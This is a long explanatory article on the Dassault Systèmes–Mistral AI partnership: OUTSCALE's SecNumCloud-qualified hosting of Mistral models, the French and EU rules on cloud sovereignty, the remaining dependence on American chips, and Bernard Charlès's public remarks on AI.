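# Bernard Charlès and the Dassault Systèmes partnership with Mistral AI

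## The companies, the sovereign cloud and the first agreement of July 2024

Dassault Systèmes, a French maker of industrial design software, and Mistral AI, a French developer of large language models, announced a partnership on 1 July 2024. Dassault Systèmes agreed to offer Mistral's models on OUTSCALE, its own cloud business, and to bring language models into the software that its industrial customers use. In November 2025 the companies added Mistral's assistant for organisations and its development platform to the cloud offer. They market the offer to regulated industries and public bodies in Europe as "sovereign", meaning that customers can use AI without putting their data within reach of foreign governments. The dispute about the deal is over how much independence it provides. Running a French model on a French host avoids relying on the large American cloud companies, but an AI service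 also needs chips and other software, and American firms dominate both. Bernard Charlès was executive chairman of Dassault Systèmes until February 2026 and spoke publicly about AI and European industry, but other executives spoke for the company in both announcements.

### The companies

Dassault Systèmes was founded in 1981. Engineers use its programs, including CATIA and SOLIDWORKS, to design products, simulate their behaviour and plan their manufacture. The company uses the term "virtual twin" for a computer model of a product, factory or body that can be tested by simulation. In the profile attached to the 2024 announcement, it reported more than 350,000 customers in over 150 countries. Design files are the most valuable thing many of these customers own, which gives Dassault Systèmes a reason to run its own cloud, OUTSCALE. OUTSCALE's basic product is infrastructure as a service (IaaS),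 the rental of processing power, storage and networks on which customers install their own software.

Mistral AI was about a year old when it signed the first agreement. Timothée Lacroix, Guillaume Lample and Arthur Mensch founded the company in Paris in mid-2023, and Mensch is its chief executive.

Charlès joined Dassault Systèmes in 1983. According to his biography in Candriam's *Investor Seminar* (2025), he was chief executive from 1995 to 2022, chairman and chief executive in 2023, and executive chairman from January 2024. Pascal Daloz was chief executive by then, so the company made the Mistral agreement during Daloz's tenure, with Charlès chairing the board.

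### What makes a cloud "sovereign"

A company that rents computing keeps its data on machines owned by someone else, so the laws that bind the owner matter to the customer. A sovereign cloud is rented computing run so that foreign governments and companies cannot lawfully or practically reach the customer's data. Preventing legal access and preventing practical access require different safeguards. A provider that is subject to no foreign law may still give a subcontractor abroad an administrator's password. If a provider has all its servers and employees in France but a parent company in the United States, an American court can order the parent to produce the data.

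French officials worry a good deal about the second case. In its *Recommandations pour l'hébergement dans le cloud*, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI lists, among the threats to cloud services, laws that a state applies beyond its own borders to make hosts give their customers' data to the authorities. The usual example is the US *CLOUD Act* (2018), which grew out of a dispute between Microsoft and the US government over data that the company stored in Ireland. The older Stored Communications Act allowed American courts to order technology companies to disclose customers' communications, and Microsoft contested whether such an order could reach data abroad. Congress passed the CLOUD Act shortly before the Supreme Court was due to decide, and in April 2018 the court declared the case moot.

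The new provision, section 2713, requires providers of communication or remote computing services to preserve or disclose the contents of communications and other customer records within their "possession, custody, or control", whether these are stored inside or outside the United States. Swire (2020), in *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control*, identifies control, rather than location, as the deciding factor. An American cloud company therefore cannot put data beyond the reach of an American warrant by storing it in a data centre near Paris.

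This falls well short of open access. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains that a warrant for the contents of communications must come from a US court, on probable cause to believe that they contain evidence of a crime. An aircraft maker worried about its drawings is not an obvious target for such a warrant. But Europeans are also concerned about laws written for other purposes. EUISS, the EU's institute for security studies, lists the Patriot Act and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act beside the CLOUD Act, and intelligence agencies can take an interest in a customer without suspecting it of a crime.

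Section 2713 does not mention the provider's nationality either. A European group with business in the United States could also face an American order, and the outcome would depend on whether the court had jurisdiction over the group and whether the company before it controlled the data. Dassault Systèmes has American subsidiaries. French ownership makes it much harder to reach OUTSCALE with such an order than to reach an American company's French data centre, but ownership alone does not rule one out, which is why the French rules specify in such detail who can access what.

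Another fear, separate from disclosure, is that a foreign provider might cut off the service. The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) cites the risk that unilateral decisions abroad could disrupt services in Europe. According to the Commission, three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, while EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered.

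### What SecNumCloud 3.2 requires

SecNumCloud is ANSSI's security qualification for cloud services. Most of its rulebook covers ordinary security, such as encryption, access control, physical protection of buildings, backups and penetration tests. Version 3.2, which ANSSI issued on 8 March 2022, mainly added protection against non-European law. The details below come from the rulebook, ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d’informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022).

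The provider must store and process customers' data in the European Union. It must also keep and process technical data there, such as administrators' identities, activity logs, certificates and access settings, from which an outsider could learn a good deal about a customer even without the files. Staff must administer and supervise the service from within the EU. The provider may offer customer support from elsewhere, but only if it lists the operations that support staff can perform from abroad and controls and supervises their access from inside the EU.

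The ownership rules require the provider to have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in an EU member state. Shareholders based outside the EU may not hold, directly or indirectly, more than 24% of the capital or voting rights individually, or more than 39% collectively. Two such investors with 20% and 18% would comply, but a third with 5% would take the total to 43%, above the collective limit. If the shares trade on a regulated market, ANSSI counts only holders who have had to declare their stake under the French commercial code, so small non-EU shareholdings bought on the stock exchange do not count towards that limit. Non-EU shareholders also may not hold a veto under a contract or the company's statutes, or any right to appoint the majority of its governing bodies.

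ANSSI allows a qualified provider to buy from foreign suppliers. A supplier headquartered outside the EU, or controlled by a non-EU company, must have no technical means of obtaining the data that the service handles. The supplier must also either hold the SecNumCloud qualification itself or leave the provider with "operating autonomy", which ANSSI defines as the ability to keep the cloud service running with the provider's own skills or with services available from at least two other companies. This second requirement addresses the fear that a foreign supplier could cut off the service.

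Customers also get contractual rights. The contract must fall under the law of an EU member state. The provider has one month to tell customers of any legal, organisational or technical change that could affect compliance with the rules on foreign law, and customers can leave without penalty if the service loses its qualification. On request, the provider must also supply material for assessing the risk of the customer's data falling under the law of a non-EU state. ANSSI evidently sees that risk as one to assess and reduce. Dassault Systèmes made a stronger claim in *OUTSCALE EXPERIENCES in the Era of AI and Sovereignty* (2024), telling customers that the qualification "ensures" protection of hosted data from extraterritorial laws.

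A SecNumCloud qualification applies to a particular service, so software does not become qualified just by running on OUTSCALE. OUTSCALE's *SecNumCloud 3.2, the Security Visa from ANSSI* describes a "principle of composition", under which a software publisher whose product runs on qualified infrastructure can seek qualification for the software alone, without having to qualify the data centre again.

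SecNumCloud qualification matters commercially in France because the state requires it for some of its own business. The "cloud au centre" policy obliges administrations to use SecNumCloud services for data classed as sensitive, according to ANSSI's *SecNumCloud fournisseurs service cloud*. In a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the government wrote that Amazon's "European Sovereign Cloud" would have to meet the version 3.2 criteria, including those on non-European law, to qualify. Boero (2026), in *Le géant français OVHcloud décroche la prestigieuse qualification SecNumCloud pour son cloud*, reported that a regulatory order later imposed the framework for the state's sensitive data, taking effect in August 2026.

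### "The highest security certification in Europe"

When the partners extended their deal in November 2025, they described OUTSCALE as the first cloud to receive "the highest security certification in Europe". Dassault Systèmes' *A New Era of Sovereign AI* (2025), the source of the phrase, does not name the certification, but the company's earlier publicity leaves little doubt that it meant SecNumCloud 3.2. OUTSCALE obtained that qualification in 2023, before any other cloud by the company's account. A French agency awards SecNumCloud against French criteria. No European body has ranked it above other countries' schemes, and the EU has no cloud certificate of its own to compare it with.

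The EU has been trying for years to produce a European certification scheme for cloud services, the EUCS. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published a first draft in December 2020. Some member states wanted the scheme to include a sovereignty requirement because of the American access laws, and governments have disagreed about that ever since. National experts were due to discuss approval on 18 June 2024, two weeks before Dassault Systèmes and Mistral announced their partnership, but the item was taken off the agenda the weekend before the meeting. Agence Europe's *Adoption of European Cyber Certification Scheme postponed once again* attributed the delay to the sovereignty criteria, particularly missing guidance from the Commission on what national governments could add. France had a good deal at stake because national schemes, including its own, should normally disappear once the European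 one is in force.

In January 2026 the Commission proposed to separate technical security from sovereignty. Under its draft revision of the Cybersecurity Act, European certificates would address only technical risks and would stay voluntary unless another law made them compulsory, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026). The Commission addressed sovereignty in the Cloud and AI Development Act, which it proposed on 3 June 2026. The EUCS had still not been adopted by then, and the Commission promised only that work on it would resume. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity package questions answers* lists one adopted scheme, the EUCC of 2024, which is based on the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of technology products.

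The proposed Act would create four assurance levels for clouds that serve the public sector, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at Covington. The first level requires infrastructure and customer data to be in the EU. The second adds staff in the EU and a European cloud certificate. The third requires the provider to be under EU ownership and control, with an exception for approved partner countries. The fourth removes that exception and requires effective control over all the service's software components, including their design and future development. SecNumCloud's chapter on foreign law does not go that far, because it lets a provider rely on foreign software if the supplier has no access to the data and the service can continue without it. Hogan Lovells' *The EU’s Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* nonetheless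 treats the French regime as one of the models that the proposal seeks to scale up. The Act was still a proposal when the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) was last updated on 18 November 2026.

The company's phrase is therefore best read as advertising for a real achievement. SecNumCloud 3.2 is a demanding standard, with requirements on foreign ownership and access that the EU has so far only proposed. The word "first" also describes the situation in 2023. LeMagIT's *SecNumCloud : le cloud public d'OVHcloud et l'IaaS de Numspot obtiennent la qualification* (2026) reported that the French competitor OVHcloud had also obtained the qualification for a public cloud service by September 2026.

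### The agreement of 1 July 2024

The announcement by Dassault Systèmes (2024) and Mistral contained two promises, which differ in what they require and in whom they serve.

The first was a new OUTSCALE service called "Large Language Models as a Service", or LLMaaS. OUTSCALE would host Mistral's commercial models, and customers would pay to use them there without sending data to a cloud outside Europe. The companies said the service benefited from high security standards "including SecNumCloud". Under the principle of composition, this means that the underlying infrastructure is qualified, but it leaves open whether the model service is too. OUTSCALE launched LLMaaS on 17 September 2024, eleven weeks after the announcement. It recommended combining the models with retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages in the customer's own documents and passes them to the model with the question.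 The documents stay in the customer's storage, and the model receives only what is needed for each request.

The second promise concerned Dassault Systèmes' own industrial software. The company said "generative experiences" would "reveal and navigate, in seconds, large universes of industry knowledge and know-how" for its 350,000 industrial customers. In other words, an engineer could ask about a company's accumulated designs and documents and get an answer at once. Florence Hu-Aubigny, the executive vice president for research and development, linked this to the virtual twins and spoke of combining language models with scientific modelling and simulation.

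Hosting a finished model is a fairly contained job, and any organisation that builds its own applications can use the result. Putting language models into industrial software means changing products that manufacturers already depend on, where a fluent but wrong answer about a part or a material could be expensive. The companies also committed to much less on the industrial software. They gave the cloud service a name, a host and a security standard, but said only that the industrial software would draw on Mistral's models, without naming a product in which customers would find them. The announcements that followed in 2025 mainly concerned the cloud service, so they are poor evidence that the companies kept their promise about the industrial software.

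The partners disclosed little else about the agreement. They named one model, Mistral's "Large", and published no price, launch date or duration. They did not mention exclusivity or an investment by either company in the other. On the published terms, Mistral could still sell the same models through other clouds, including American ones, and Dassault Systèmes could use other developers' models in its software. Computer Weekly covered the deal largely in the companies' own words. Customers choosing LLMaaS in 2024 could read in ANSSI's rules what OUTSCALE had to do to keep its qualification, but they could not find out from any public document how long Mistral had agreed to supply the models.

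## What was put on OUTSCALE in 2025 and what it protects

In 2024, LLMaaS customers rented a language model on a machine at OUTSCALE and had to build the application around it themselves. In 2025, OUTSCALE added a ready-made assistant for employees and a platform where developers could build and run their own applications.

### The launches

OUTSCALE announced both products at its annual customer event on 5 June 2025 and promised them for September. OUTSCALE (2025) said Le Chat would bring a company's data, tools and staff together in one interface and write reports, marketing content and code. La Plateforme offered developers a catalogue of Mistral's models and some tools for particular jobs, such as Document AI, which extracts text from scanned pages. Some of the models were open source, while others had what OUTSCALE called "close weights". Weights are the numbers a model learns in training.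 If Mistral keeps them private, a customer needs Mistral's agreement to run the model anywhere.

On 24 June, OUTSCALE added that customers would be able to fine-tune models (train them further on their own examples), moderate their output, and manage logs and user access. Jérôme Sandrini, OUTSCALE's chief revenue officer, called the offer "a sovereign and secure alternative to ChatGPT". The company also claimed to have cut processing time for certain finance cases from two days to two hours, but it did not name the customer or explain how it measured the change.

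The September opening was gradual, at least for the assistant. In mid-September the company was still inviting organisations to apply for "exclusive, early access" through OUTSCALE's form *Why become one of the first users?*, and asking for feedback in return.

By October OUTSCALE had added two more models, Mistral Medium and Mistral Embed. Medium handles images as well as text and can take in long documents. Embed converts a passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that software can find related passages even when they use different words. Retrieval, which OUTSCALE had recommended in 2024, depends on this kind of search, and customers could now use Mistral's models both to find the documents and to write the answer. In *OUTSCALE enriches its offering with Mistral Embed & Mistral Medium*, Deun rated Medium's performance as comparable to "over 90% of leading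 market models", without naming the models or the tests.

On 26 November, at the Adopt AI event in Paris, Dassault Systèmes and Mistral announced that Le Chat Enterprise and AI Studio were available on OUTSCALE. Much of this repeated the June announcement. The main change was AI Studio, which replaced La Plateforme and which Mistral had introduced only a month earlier, according to Dataconomy's *Mistral AI takes on Google with enterprise AI Studio* (2025). By June 2026, Mistral had renamed the assistant Vibe and the platform Mistral Studio.

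*MISTRAL ESR* (2026), by Amue, the French universities' shared IT agency, lists Le Chat's functions for a separate university trial that did not use OUTSCALE. They include connectors to other software, web search, a document library, a protected space for running code, and a "Memories" function that adapts answers to the user. Employees can also build agents without writing code, and these agents carry out a series of steps on their own.

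### What AI Studio does

In November the partners named the parts of AI Studio without explaining them. One part, the inference engine, is the program that loads a model onto GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation, and produces the answers. A good engine gets more work out of each chip. OVHcloud's *Mistral Small 24B served with vLLM and AI Deploy* describes vLLM, an open-source engine that keeps regrouping incoming requests so that the GPU is never idle, and arranges the GPU's memory to waste less of it.

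Caching stores the results of earlier work, so if fifty employees ask about the same maintenance manual, the platform can reuse part of the processing instead of reading the manual fifty times. Routing sends each request to a suitable model or machine, such as a small, cheap model for a simple question. The security controls determine who can use which models and data. Automated deployment starts the machines and installs the software, which an engineer would otherwise do by hand.

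### The claim about GPU use

In June OUTSCALE described the models on La Plateforme as "optimized to cut GPU consumption by up to half". The French version of the announcement (OUTSCALE, 2025) uses the phrase "jusqu'à deux fois", a reduction by a factor of up to two. Neither version includes a baseline or a measurement, and the partners did not repeat the figure in November.

The claim has no baseline. The company may have compared the optimised models with the same models running on an ordinary engine, with larger models that do the same job, or with a competitor's models. Halving GPU use would be impressive compared with a well-run vLLM installation, but not compared with a careless one, since any host can install vLLM for free. "Up to" also makes the figure a maximum, so a customer who needed eight GPUs might now need four, seven or still eight. Buyers have reason to treat the claim as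 advertising until OUTSCALE publishes a test.

### Buying and deploying a model

Customers buy the products on the OUTSCALE Marketplace, an online catalogue. OUTSCALE's public document *Subscribing to a Mistral LLM Service and Deploying it* describes the procedure for single models. OUTSCALE must first approve the organisation. The customer then subscribes to a model, chooses a private network and firewall rules, and starts the deployment. The Marketplace creates a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software on a larger physical server) with a GPU attached and the model installed. The machine is ready after about ten minutes. The customer pays monthly, and in full for any month begun.

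These machines run in cloudgouv-eu-west-1, the region that holds the SecNumCloud qualification. In *How to deploy Codestral on OUTSCALE’s sovereign and secure infrastructure?*, Robert demonstrated the process with Codestral, Mistral's model for writing code, on a machine with two Nvidia L40 GPUs. The customer's software sends requests directly to that machine, so they do not pass through Mistral's servers.

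The server meets France's strictest cloud standard, but the setup leaves some of the security to the customer. According to OUTSCALE's *Querying a Mistral Model*, requests travel over unencrypted HTTP. OUTSCALE says these deployments do not yet support SSL, the usual encryption for web traffic, and advises customers not to expose the machine to the internet. Yet Robert's tutorial tells readers to attach a public IP address. Firewall rules can restrict who connects to that address, but they do not encrypt the traffic. A company that followed the tutorial without adding a protected connection, such as a VPN, would be sending confidential source code across the internet in readable form.

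Mistral AI's public instructions, *Outscale*, still listed only three models in August 2026, all from 2024. For the assistant and AI Studio, OUTSCALE's product page, *AI Studio and Le Chat Enterprise*, invites customers to get in touch and offers specialists to help with deployment.

### An illustration: one question about a design file

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a French aerospace company opens Le Chat Enterprise on OUTSCALE, attaches the confidential design file for a wing bracket, and asks what load the bracket must withstand.

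Mistral wrote the assistant, and it runs on OUTSCALE's machines. The partners have promised support from experts at both companies but did not explain in their announcements whose staff run the assistant daily. The employer's administrators can probably see the file, as can any colleague with access to the same document library, and support staff might see it while fixing a fault. Both suppliers are French, so French and EU law apply. The product page includes a promise that all processed data stays on OUTSCALE's infrastructure, but it also lists web searches as a feature. A search normally sends its terms to an outside service, so if the assistant turned the engineer's question into a search, some of the wording could leave OUTSCALE even though the file stayed there.

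**The model** runs on a virtual machine at OUTSCALE, also under French law. It needs readable text, so encrypting the stored file does not hide its contents during processing. Answering a question does not change the model's weights, so information about the bracket does not become part of the model. Copies may remain in the conversation history or the logs, depending on the settings.

OUTSCALE developed and operates TINA OS, the cloud software that creates and separates the virtual machines. Whoever controls this software could technically read what the machines process, so the customer relies on OUTSCALE's staff and rules. OUTSCALE's *SecNumCloud Service Agreement* (2026) requires staff to ask for the customer's consent before looking at its data to solve a problem. Administrators on call may connect remotely, but only from computers they use for nothing else. French law governs the agreement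 unless the parties choose otherwise. An American court might still try to reach OUTSCALE through the group's American subsidiaries, though it would face the legal obstacles described earlier.

OUTSCALE rents data centre space in France from four companies: Equinix, Interxion, Telehouse and Thésée. Equinix is American, Interxion belongs to the American company Digital Realty, and Telehouse belongs to the Japanese group KDDI. They supply the building, electricity, cooling, fire detection and guards, and their sites are subject to French law. An American court order to Equinix or Digital Realty would achieve little, because a landlord without passwords or encryption keys has no readable files to hand over. The network operators that OUTSCALE lists include two American companies, Lumen and Cogent. They carry customers' traffic and could read it only if the customer sent it unencrypted.

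Nvidia, an American company, makes every GPU listed in OUTSCALE's *About Flexible GPUs*. The qualified region has the A100, H100, L40 and P6 models. OUTSCALE operates the chips, and Nvidia does not receive the engineer's file when they process it. However, the US government controls exports of advanced chips and could restrict sales to Europe as it has restricted sales to China.

### Control of data and independence of supply

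The engineer's employer has good control over who can read the file, and American ownership of a building or a chip design does little to weaken that control. Keeping the service running without foreign suppliers is a different problem. In ANSSI's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026), agency head Vincent Strubel lists "technological cut-off" and the reach of foreign law as separate risks. SKEMA Publika (2026), a think tank at a French business school, compares the problem to the F-35. A country can own this American fighter aircraft without being able to modify its software.

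If Nvidia stopped deliveries to Europe, OUTSCALE's installed GPUs would keep working and the design file would be no more exposed than before. But the company would have trouble replacing broken chips, adding capacity and updating the Nvidia software that runs the chips. Abilian, a French open-source software company, gave OUTSCALE the highest score for resilience to a cut-off, partly because OUTSCALE wrote its own cloud software. Abilian treated foreign chips as "residual hardware only". That view is fair for ordinary hosting, where old servers remain useful for years, but less convincing for AI, because larger models and more users require more GPUs, and OUTSCALE's catalogue contains no European ones.

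OUTSCALE's advertising blurs this difference. *Large Sovereign Language Models as a Service (LLMaaS)* advertises a "fully sovereign AI stack" that includes the GPU infrastructure, but further down it credits Nvidia's GPUs for the performance. Philippe Miltin, OUTSCALE's chief executive, was more careful in June 2025, when he argued that sovereignty complements non-European products and gives customers control over their most sensitive information. OUTSCALE has since tied itself more closely to Nvidia. In June 2026 it opened its "AI Factories", computing infrastructure for training and running models, to outside customers (OUTSCALE, 2026). The AI Factories use Nvidia's infrastructure, models and software libraries.

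### What the qualification covers

ANSSI qualified OUTSCALE's infrastructure, not Mistral's software. Its decision of 30 November 2023, which OUTSCALE attaches to the service agreement, covers only one service, an IaaS offer named "Cloud on Demand". ANSSI has qualified more than infrastructure for other providers. Its December 2025 decision for S3NS, a Thales company that uses Google's cloud technology, expressly includes platform and container services as well. Cloud Temple, another French provider, has one decision for its infrastructure and another for a software platform that runs on it.

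In June 2026 OUTSCALE committed to seeking qualification for its Kubernetes service, which manages applications across many machines, and described this as extending trust "beyond infrastructure to the platform layers". If OUTSCALE's own platform software still needed qualification in mid-2026, the 2023 decision must have been too narrow to cover Mistral's applications. The principle of composition would allow Mistral to apply for its own qualification, but the partners did not say in their 2025 announcements that it had.

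The rules on location, administration and foreign law that apply to the machines running Le Chat therefore also protect the engineer's file. Le Chat itself has not gone through the same examination under this decision. A customer that needs assurance about how the assistant separates users, what it logs or how Mistral updates it must get it from the contract or its own audit.

The 2023 decision was valid until 30 November 2026, so anyone signing after that date should ask to see the current certificate. OUTSCALE promises to notify customers if ANSSI renews or withdraws the qualification and to attach the new certificate to the agreement.

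### Risks that remain with the customer

The French government wrote, in a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, that SecNumCloud services assure the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. Integrity here means that nobody has improperly altered the data, not that an AI's answer is correct. Even if OUTSCALE met every requirement, Le Chat could misread the drawing and give the engineer the wrong load for the bracket, so the employer would still need a qualified person to check the figure.

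Access settings can also cause a leak without any foreign involvement. If an administrator connects the assistant to a shared drive and lets the whole company search it, an employee in marketing could ask about wing brackets and receive a summary of the confidential file. OUTSCALE's agreement makes customers responsible for their own information systems and data, so this mistake would be the company's. If the company keeps the original design file in an American cloud service and connects that service to Le Chat, the original remains subject to American law, however well OUTSCALE protects the copy it processes.

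## What Charlès said, and who made the public case for the deal

Executives running the businesses involved made the public case for the partnership. In the July 2024 announcement, Dassault Systèmes quoted Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, and Florence Hu-Aubigny, its own head of research and development. Mensch spoke of a "shared mission" of spreading generative AI, and Hu-Aubigny wanted "a strong technological ecosystem" for industry. In November 2025 the only person quoted was Philippe Miltin, chief executive of OUTSCALE, who said the partnership would speed up the adoption of sovereign cloud for AI in Europe.

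Charlès was executive chairman on both dates. There is no known statement by him about Mistral, sovereign cloud or a European AI stack from 2024 to 2026, so there is no basis for attributing the companies' reasons for the deal to him. He may have discussed these subjects in the French Senate, whose economic affairs committee called him to a hearing on 27 November 2024, five months after the first agreement. The Senate's notice gives his name and position but no topics.

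### Charlès on know-how, virtual twins and AI

Charlès did speak about AI in his own company's software. In February 2025 Dassault Systèmes launched 3D UNIV+RSES, a new generation of products that combine virtual twins with generative AI. In the launch announcement, which Dogfinance republished in French, Charlès argued that virtual twins had to be accessible to everyone for companies to create and secure their most valuable intellectual property. He promised that Dassault Systèmes would be their trusted partner.

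In a joint letter in Dassault Systèmes' *2024 Corporate Report*, Charlès and Pascal Daloz, the chief executive, predicted a "Generative Economy" in which an organisation's knowledge and know-how would be its main competitive advantage and serve as "a powerful currency". On this view, an aircraft maker's drawings, simulations and records of past mistakes are worth at least as much as its factories. A virtual twin keeps that knowledge in a form that colleagues can reuse. It also gives AI material to work with and provides a way to check the results. For example, a program might propose a lighter bracket, and a simulation could show whether it would break.

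In the letter, Charlès and Daloz also called 3D UNIV+RSES the most powerful environment both for training the company's "industrial AI engines" and for protecting customers' intellectual property. They did not say there whether the engines would learn from customers' designs, or explain how the company would keep one manufacturer's methods from helping a competitor. A French host can protect a design from an American court, but that protection does not resolve these questions.

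Charlès had a large financial interest in the success of these products. According to the same report, he held 2.6% of the company's capital, worth about €1.2 billion at the end-of-2024 market value.

His interest in industrial knowledge also led him to write *The Industry Renaissance* with the philosopher Pierre Musso. According to Candriam's biography of Charlès, the book is about the power of "virtual universes" to transform industry sustainably.

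Charlès made his fullest recent remarks on AI in a 1 July 2026 interview with the alumni association of his old engineering school (ENS Paris-Saclay Alumni, *Bernard Charlès*, 2026). He called AI "simply a technology—a language serving human imagination" and told students it gave them an opportunity to tackle problems in healthcare, energy and housing. He expected future achievements to come from people cooperating with intelligent machines, with human beings "at the centre" and intuition guiding the work. He also thought AI made it more important for engineers to express themselves precisely, a skill he credited to his teachers.

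Charlès told the interviewer that he hoped to contribute to Europe's industrial renewal, which he described as a collective effort to make products that society needs. He did not connect this to European clouds or chips. His main example of what software can do for industry was an American aircraft, the Boeing 777, which he said 8,000 engineers in 60 countries had designed entirely in 3D. He also recalled persuading Serge Dassault to list the company on Nasdaq in 1996, because he believed in succeeding abroad before seeking recognition at home. These remarks do not establish whether he supported or opposed digital sovereignty.

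In these statements, Charlès did not discuss AI safety or whether AI could cause a catastrophe. His remark about keeping people at the centre was about creative work, and neither it nor his silence is evidence of his views on catastrophic risk.

The company has taken positions on responsible AI, but Charlès did not present them. Dassault Systèmes (2024) announced on 25 September 2024 that it had signed the AI Pact, a voluntary European Commission initiative to prepare organisations for the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to adopting an AI governance strategy, identifying the systems they use in high-risk sectors and training their staff. Daloz gave the quotation for that announcement. The company also writes in its *AI Ethics Charter* that it expects clients, partners and suppliers to follow its ethical principles when they develop or use AI. That would include Mistral, though such an expectation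 is much weaker than a contractual term.

### The argument for European infrastructure

Dassault Systèmes' executives made their case in fragments, across announcements, a blog post and a parliamentary hearing. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. An industrial company's most valuable asset is its know-how.
2. AI needs access to that know-how to be of much use to the company.
3. A cloud under foreign control exposes the know-how that the company puts on it.
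4. Industrial companies should therefore run AI models on European infrastructure.

Charlès and Daloz both said that know-how is the main asset. Daloz had already made the point alone when Dassault Systèmes signed the AI Pact. In the company's announcement, he called intellectual property the "most powerful competitive asset" its customers have.

The company's product plans assume that AI needs access to this knowledge. An assistant cannot help an engineer reuse an old design it cannot read, and Charlès and Daloz wrote that 3D UNIV+RSES would let customers make full use of their existing design data. Sébastien Lescop, head of the competitor Cloud Temple, stated the premise more directly on 21 April 2026, when five French cloud companies gave evidence to a National Assembly inquiry into France's digital dependencies. He argued that earlier technology processed data, while AI processes knowledge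 and assists with medical, legal and strategic decisions (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2026). A manufacturer that runs AI on infrastructure it does not control therefore risks losing control of its reasoning as well as its files.

Miltin argued against foreign clouds under oath at the same hearing, warning of three kinds of dependency. Legal dependency is exposure to foreign access laws like the CLOUD Act, and he named China, India, Canada, Brazil and Australia as well as the United States. Operational dependency means the customer does not control who administers the machines or has access to them. Technological dependency is gradual lock-in to proprietary software, which makes changing supplier increasingly expensive.

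He considered the cost of lock-in more important than the possibility of a foreign supplier cutting off service. He told the deputies that American software companies kept raising their prices, and that customers who had built everything around their services could not easily leave. He added that OUTSCALE charges no exit fees. This is a good argument for avoiding lock-in, but it has little to do with protecting secrets, and it applies equally to a French supplier that locks in its customers.

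David Chassan, OUTSCALE's chief strategy officer, made the broadest case for European infrastructure. He represented OUTSCALE at the Summit on European Digital Sovereignty in Berlin in November 2025, where ministers and technology companies discussed reducing Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers. In OUTSCALE's *European Digital Sovereignty*, published the next day, Chassan said Europe should be "an actor, not a spectator" in its digital future and compared sovereign AI and cloud to energy and defence. The company presented its work with Mistral as an example of the cooperation Europe needed.

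Mensch gave a more economic reason to the National Assembly's inquiry on 12 May 2026. According to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*, he argued that the next two years would decide whether Europe kept a meaningful share of the value AI creates or became a customer of American and Chinese suppliers. This concern is separate from the risk of foreign governments looking at European companies' files.

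Miltin's recommendation was more modest than Chassan's language. As in June 2025, he presented sovereign services as a complement to American clouds, which organisations could keep using for less sensitive work. He said French providers could not replace the American companies overnight and did not need to.

### Who benefits from the argument

These speakers all had a commercial interest. OUTSCALE earns money when a customer decides that an American cloud is too risky, and Mistral gains when a customer prefers a European model. The panel of 21 April was less varied than it looked, because Dassault Systèmes also co-founded NumSpot, another of the five companies, and owns shares in it. NumSpot builds its platform on OUTSCALE's infrastructure.

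Dassault Systèmes also joined 11 other companies to create the European Sovereign Tech Industry Alliance (ESTIA), with a formal launch planned for 2026. Dassault Systèmes lists OVHcloud, Orange, Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits among the other founders. The founders want a clear legal definition of sovereign cloud, and want public bodies to act as an "anchor customer" (a large early buyer whose orders support the market) for services that process sensitive data.

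Most of ESTIA's founders sell cloud, telecoms or other digital services, so a law that defined "sovereign" in their favour could bring them a great deal of public money. Octave Klaba, the head of OVHcloud, estimated at the April hearing that Europe's public sector spends about €10 billion a year with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. But Airbus, another founder, is a major user of Dassault Systèmes' software and has its own aircraft designs to protect, which suggests that the demand for sovereign cloud does not come only from the companies selling it.

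### The weakest step

The weakest part of the argument is its remedy for the danger of foreign clouds, "European infrastructure", because a French host still runs its AI models on American chips.

OUTSCALE's post about the Berlin summit quotes Miltin as saying the company has "no technological dependency on the United States". Five months later he told the deputies that OUTSCALE could obtain its infrastructure from two sources, whether in Europe, the United States or Asia. He also said that it uses outside data centres and that few companies supply the infrastructure AI requires. These statements are compatible if technological dependency means only lock-in to proprietary software, as Miltin described it at the hearing. The claim is reasonable in that sense, because OUTSCALE developed its own cloud software from open-source components. But the Berlin post does not include that definition,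 and customers reading it would probably assume the claim covered hardware too.

A second source of supply is useful for ordinary servers but helps much less with AI, because OUTSCALE relies on Nvidia. Miltin told the inquiry that the French manufacturer Bull would supply the equipment for OUTSCALE's AI Factories. Buying from Bull keeps some work and expertise in France but doesn't end the reliance on Nvidia. Miltin warned the deputies that painting American technology in French or European colours gives no technological independence. Mistral faces the same difficulty. In *‘Getting control where we can’*, which covers a discussion with Mistral's co-founder Timothée Lacroix, Gerut (2026) pointed out that Europe wants sovereign AI while most of the chips come from the United States.

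Damien Lucas, the head of the French cloud company Scaleway, told the inquiry that Europe has too few server manufacturers to build truly independent clouds. He also objected to putting European clouds in American-owned data centres, because the owner could switch them off. OUTSCALE has American landlords, who may be able to stop its service even if they cannot read customers' files. Lucas was promoting his own company, a competitor of OUTSCALE that promises European-owned data centres. But he admitted that such centres had no capacity left in France, so OUTSCALE would find it hard to follow his advice for now.

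Lucas also set a stricter test for protection against foreign law, saying that Scaleway accepts no shareholders, subsidiaries or staff outside Europe. Miltin told the same hearing that OUTSCALE's ownership and organisation put it beyond the reach of extraterritorial laws. Dassault Systèmes has American subsidiaries, so it would fail Scaleway's test, and Miltin went too far in claiming that there is no risk.

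The argument also omits a simpler option. A manufacturer worried about its designs could run an open model on its own computers, without an outside cloud. Lucas would answer that modern GPUs need so much power and cooling that they have to be in a data centre. That is an obstacle for a small engineering firm, but a large aerospace or car company may already have a suitable building and the staff to run it.

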